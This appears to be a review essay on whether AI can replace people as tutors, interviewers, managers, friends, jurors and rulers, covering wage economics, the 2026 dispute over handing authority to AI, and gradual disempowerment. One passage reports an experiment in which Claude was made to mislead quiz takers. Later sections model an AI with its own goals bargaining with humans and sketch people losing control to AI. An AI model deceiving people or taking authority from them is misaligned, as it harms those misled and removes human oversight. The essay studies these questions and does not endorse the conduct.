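*StudentBench* (2026) used the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, to compare students taught by AI tutors, students taught one-to-one by people in live video calls, and students with no tutoring. Learning gains from AI and human tutors were equivalent, in that the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about four percentage points either way. The AI tutors had only two simple prompts, so better software might improve them.

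*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with Google's LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it, so the trial compares human tutors working alone with human tutors supervising an AI.

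In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored higher soon afterward and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

Outside supervised experiments, students can let AI do the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students working unsupervised took less time to finish mathematics problems that AI could solve, but did worse on them in supervised tests. The study compared students before and after the release, so other changes may have contributed. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), what students retained after seven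 weeks depended on how their later practice with AI was organised.

None of these three studies compares AI with a human teacher over time, so the claim that AI teaches as well as people rests on short-term tests. There is even less evidence about motivation. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment enjoyed learning more with AI, but they had agreed to take part and were supervised. A schoolteacher also has to get bored 14-year-olds to start an exercise and keep them interested from week to week.

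### Hiring and managing

The best field evidence on management is about job interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to different kinds of interview. Compared with human interviews, AI voice interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work and staying at least a month.

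Few studies in this field measure real outcomes on such a large scale. However, people still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The experiment covered only one recruitment company and one type of job, and staying for a month doesn't show that someone does the job well.

Some applicants also dislike AI interviews or don't bother with them. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more. An employer who hires only from this group could get keener staff even if the AI is no better than a human interviewer at judging them.

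Evidence on AI that directs people's daily work is weaker. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on an online platform for small paid tasks. Workers with AI managers and workers with human managers did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue. In five other studies, people under an algorithmic manager felt lower in status and had more negative emotions. Some of those studies used GPT-3, which is now very old.

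Workers in longer-term jobs described a different problem in interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026). They said that colleagues presumed the AI's instructions were correct, and one missed the contact with managers and other workers "because there is so much less interaction". Interviews can't show how common this is, but they reveal a loss that wouldn't appear in a measure of completed tasks. During a conversation about next week's shifts, a worker may also mention that a machine is unsafe or that two colleagues have stopped speaking.

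### Beyond one meeting between strangers

The quiz experiment shows how much reputation can matter in social roles. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further one. After quiz takers saw Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. In the same situation, they followed human persuaders almost as often as before. The experiment required Claude to mislead people, so an AI that was always honest might keep its advantage, or even build more trust than a person could.

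A shared history can give a person an advantage over an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead over human strangers may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. A teacher, for example, may know that a pupil's work got worse when the pupil's parents separated. An AI with a good enough memory could know this too, so a fair comparison would use a person and an AI that had each worked with the same pupil for a year.

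Physical presence may matter less for persuasion than people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Presence probably matters more in a classroom, where a teacher can see who has stopped listening, or in a workplace where two people are about to fight.

Groups bring problems that one-to-one chats don't have, such as alliances and people who follow the majority. In the bargaining game, the penalty for an AI label was 22 pence a round when most players appeared to be human, compared with 12 pence otherwise. An AI manager or teacher would usually be the only AI in a group of people.

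## Are there roles that only a human can fill?

Some roles depend partly on who fills them. An AI could give better advice than a friend, or reach more accurate verdicts than a jury, without being a friend or a jury. But most paid work isn't like this, and a preference for humans protects a role only while the people who hold it have the money or political power to act on it.

### Would anyone mind a secret replacement?

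If a machine secretly took someone's place and got equal or better results, the people it served might lose nothing they cared about, in which case only the results matter in that role. But if they would feel cheated on finding out, it matters who fills the role.

Patients value a surgeon's work mostly for its results. If 2% of patients died after operations by humans and 1% after operations by an AI, insisting on human surgeons would cause 100 more deaths in every 10,000 operations. Patients might still want a person to explain the risks and answer for mistakes, but few would accept twice the risk of death to have a human operate.

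IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any person. People still follow human tournaments, where taking advice from a program is cheating. Spectators want a contest between people, so a player who secretly used a program's better moves would ruin it.

A jury is meant to reach the right verdict and to give ordinary citizens a say in when the state may punish one of them. An AI might reach the right verdict more often, although this would be hard to prove because most trials have no independent record of what happened. But an AI can't give citizens that say, however accurate it is, because it isn't one of them. A parliament could change the law to let AI serve on juries, so this barrier lasts only as long as people want to keep it.

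Friends and parents are harder to replace, even with other humans. If a kinder and funnier stranger took the place of your oldest friend, you would still have lost your friend. A child doesn't want the best available parent instead of her own, so it makes little sense to ask whether an AI could outperform her mother at being her mother. But newcomers can grow into these roles, as adoptive parents do through years of care and by taking on legal duties. An AI could provide much of the care, but to be a parent it would also have to be able to commit itself to the child.

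### Can an AI be a friend?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that each knows the other does. A person can't be friends with wine, because a drinker wants it to stay good only in order to drink it, and wine can't wish the drinker well. Aristotle also recognised lesser friendships based on usefulness or pleasure. AI companions already provide some of the benefits of these friendships, since they can relieve loneliness at least for a while. The best kind of friendship, between people who value each other's character, requires concern on both sides.

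Friendship also requires each friend to have a life of their own. Aristotle observed that friends want to share whatever they most enjoy in life, whether that is drinking, hunting or philosophy, so both need pursuits to share. A friend who drives across town at two in the morning gives up a night's sleep, but a chatbot gives up nothing to talk to someone, since it is talking to thousands of other people at the same time. A friend can also get bored and leave, which gives her staying some meaning, while a company can rewrite an AI companion's personality overnight.

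The philosopher John Danaher argued in a 2019 essay, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, that machines can be our friends. We can't look into other people's minds, so we believe that our friends care about us because they behave consistently as if they do over a long time. If a machine behaved the same way, Danaher argues, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He thinks we shouldn't demand proof of its inner life, since we have no such proof for our human friends.

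This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that no machine could ever care. It is weaker as a defence of today's chatbots, because kind behaviour is better evidence of caring in a person than in a chatbot. Suppose a friend cancels a holiday to sit with you in hospital. If 30% of people who cared about you would do that, and only 1% of those who didn't, the visit multiplies the odds that she cares by 30. Developers train a chatbot to write kind messages, so it would write them whether it cared or not, and the messages barely change the odds that it does. Other people also have the same kind of brain as we do, which is evidence beyond their behaviour that they can care.

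Danaher could answer that consistent behaviour involves much more than kind words. An AI would provide better evidence if it told its user unwelcome truths when flattery would have kept the subscription going. Current AI companions have little to sacrifice, and their makers profit when users stay.

People also want more from a friend than convincing behaviour. A man who learns from a diary that his friend of 20 years never liked him has lost something, even if the friend always behaved perfectly. Danaher could point out that writing the diary was behaviour too, but the man is upset because his friend never felt any affection for him.

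None of this makes friendship exclusively human. Anything with real concern for others and a life of its own would meet Aristotle's conditions, whatever it was made of. But nobody has a reliable way to find out whether an AI has these things.

### Who answers for a decision?

A surgeon who operates while drunk can lose her licence and go to prison. It is hard to see how a court could punish an AI. It can't be imprisoned, and deleting one copy may leave thousands of identical ones running. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through "A-corps", companies with human owners and their own assets. A victim would then have someone to sue, and the owners would have a reason to be careful. This deals with compensation better than with blame, since a bereaved family may also want someone to understand and regret having caused the death.

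Another solution is to make a person formally responsible for what an AI decides. That works only if the person can understand the decisions and has time to change them. Someone who must approve 960 decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, so their role is mostly to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is more hopeful about human responsibility. Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a team could produce only 1.5 times as much. Narayanan expects many professionals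 to become something like crane operators, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting.

People still do the deciding and delivering partly because AI is unreliable. Narayanan's team found that models' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability, which includes consistency and detecting their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability catches up, keeping a person in control will be a choice. Narayanan says a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI did what people wanted, and that preventing it will take policy and politics.

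Political authority depends even less on skill. A mayor has the right to set bus fares because voters chose her and can remove her, even if the city's transport engineers know far more about buses. An AI that worked out better fares would be a good adviser. Voters could decide to give it the mayor's powers, but they would have to be sure they could take those powers back.

### The dispute of November 2026

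Whether people should ever hand over authority to AI became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and predicted in 2024 that AI systems would lead research and give humans orders. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

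Rival executives had already argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said earlier that month that curing cancer but losing all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch".

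Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have long promised faster and better decisions. Amodei argued that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination in either case. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

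All three men therefore reject government by AI, at least in public, but they differ more on what to do about it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Amodei suggests limits on letting AI build its own successors. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan, and thinks every alternative to handing control to AI is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

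Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for driving but less clear for deciding who gets the next donated liver or which prisoner gets bail. An AI could make these decisions from start to finish, but they are also exercises of power over someone. A society could hand over much of its government one such task at a time without ever voting to do so.

### What people will pay a person to do

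Many roles could stay human because customers want them to. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to beat philosophers easily at logical proofs, but not at everything people want from philosophy. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) argues that people will value work partly because a human did it. For example, Taylor Swift's love songs appeal to people partly because she is a woman who has been in love. Cowen has adapted his own career by writing fewer books and making about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as he did before GPT-4.

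This fits the finding that people value the same words less once they know an AI wrote them. But that effect is usually modest, and a slight preference for humans may not outweigh a large difference in price. A parent who slightly prefers a human tutor at $40 an hour might well choose an AI at 40 cents.

The preference for humans may also support only a few people in some fields. One singer can reach a billion listeners, and Cowen expects fewer intellectuals in future, with each mattering more. A nurse or nursery teacher can look after only a few people at a time, so such work could employ far more humans if families insist on them. Cheaper AI-made goods would help, because households would have more money left to spend on human company, provided they had an income.

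### Comparative advantage without a living wage

Economists have an old argument that people will always have something to sell, even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each write contracts or design gardens.

| | Contracts per hour | Garden designs per hour | Contracts given up for one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

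The AI is better at both designing gardens and writing contracts. But it gives up five contracts for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in garden design. If the person designs one garden in the AI's place, the AI has three more minutes and can write five more contracts. Both sides gain if the person receives more than one but fewer than five contracts for the design.

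The argument shows that trade is worthwhile, but not that the person can live on it. If the AI system costs $200 an hour to rent, it produces a garden design for $10, so nobody will pay the person more than $10 for an hour's work. If the rent falls to $2, that limit falls to 10 cents. An hour's pay still buys five contracts, because contracts have become cheaper too. But the person also needs food and a home, whose prices depend on land and energy, which AI companies also want.

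Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites the economists Pascual Restrepo, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh for the general version of this result, which is that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni also cites, is more optimistic because computing is limited. If it is scarce enough, it stays expensive to rent, and wages may stay high too. But Smith makes an exception for the case where companies can turn more energy into more computing, because they might then profit by outbidding people who need that energy to live.

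Wages may rise before they fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh. While some tasks still need people, cheaper AI makes those tasks more valuable, so wages rise. As those tasks run out, too many workers compete for the few that remain, and wages collapse even before automation is complete. Narayanan points out that translator employment has stayed roughly stable even though AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. This is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but it would also fit the early part of this path.

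Hiring a person also takes time and effort, even when the wage is low. Duvenaud told the podcast 80,000 Hours that companies wouldn't want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. In the garden example, the AI needs three minutes to design the garden itself. If it also needs three minutes to brief the person and check the work, the person's help is worth nothing, whatever the computing costs.

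The limit on wages doesn't apply to a human concert or a visit from a human carer if customers don't accept a machine as a substitute. Singers and carers can buy each other's services, but to pay for food and electricity they need customers who own land, power stations or AI.

### When refusing the substitute means falling behind

Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, which argues that people could lose these roles even if everyone would prefer humans to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and governments everywhere rely on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better, organisations that keep people will lose to those that don't. As people become less necessary, strikes lose their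 force, and eventually votes may too.

A small difference in growth is enough for the second step. Suppose two companies start out equal, and the one with human managers grows by 5% a year while the one under AI management grows by 15%. After 20 years, the human-run company has only 14% of their combined sales, although it grew every year. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his personal views, Dean Ball describes owners in this position giving up control because human involvement only slows the business down. The first competitors may be people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that such teams will put pressure on purely human workers before autonomous agents do.

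Competition can change private life too. Kulveit and colleagues note that few people have a friend with unlimited patience and affection, while an AI can supply both at any hour. If your friends spend their evenings with AI companions, you will see less of them even if you never use one.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI and sharing out the money, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so can give less attention to their people.

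Mohseni has turned the idea that usefulness protects people into a small model. An AI with no concern for humans divides a fixed stock of resources with them. Let s be the share people need in order to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI, and let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI could keep without them. If people have no way to harm the AI, a bargain that leaves both sides better off exists only if:

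θ < 1 − s

If s is 10% and the AI could manage 60% of its output alone, it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep people's help, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. Once it can manage more than 90% alone, no deal is possible. The formula depends on how well the AI can do without people, not on how powerful it is. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that this independence will grow. The model also treats AI as a party with goals of its own. If AI remains a tool, people would be bargaining with whoever owns it.

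### Who would end up with the power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that if AI takes over all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them. The more likely danger is therefore that a few people end up with nearly all the power. The response estimates that every human losing control, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. The leaders of a few states and companies would foresee this loss of control, and there would be few enough of them to agree on how to stop it.

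This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, though owning something is not the same as controlling it. For example, the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. The objection is also little comfort to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares, since they would lose most of their influence either way.

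The same response asks why handing decisions to a trustworthy AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. Better decisions are a strong argument for doing so where only results matter, but they don't address Amodei's objection that people have a right to govern themselves even if they do it badly.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes a different step. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every loss of influence leads to further losses, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and change direction, sometimes before a technology has arrived. One sign of this is a Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited by Castro, in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

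Resistance to AI should work best in roles that aren't exposed to competition. A country can keep its juries human as long as its citizens want to, because its courts don't lose cases to faster courts abroad. If it required human managers in its factories, they might lose customers to factories in countries that didn't.
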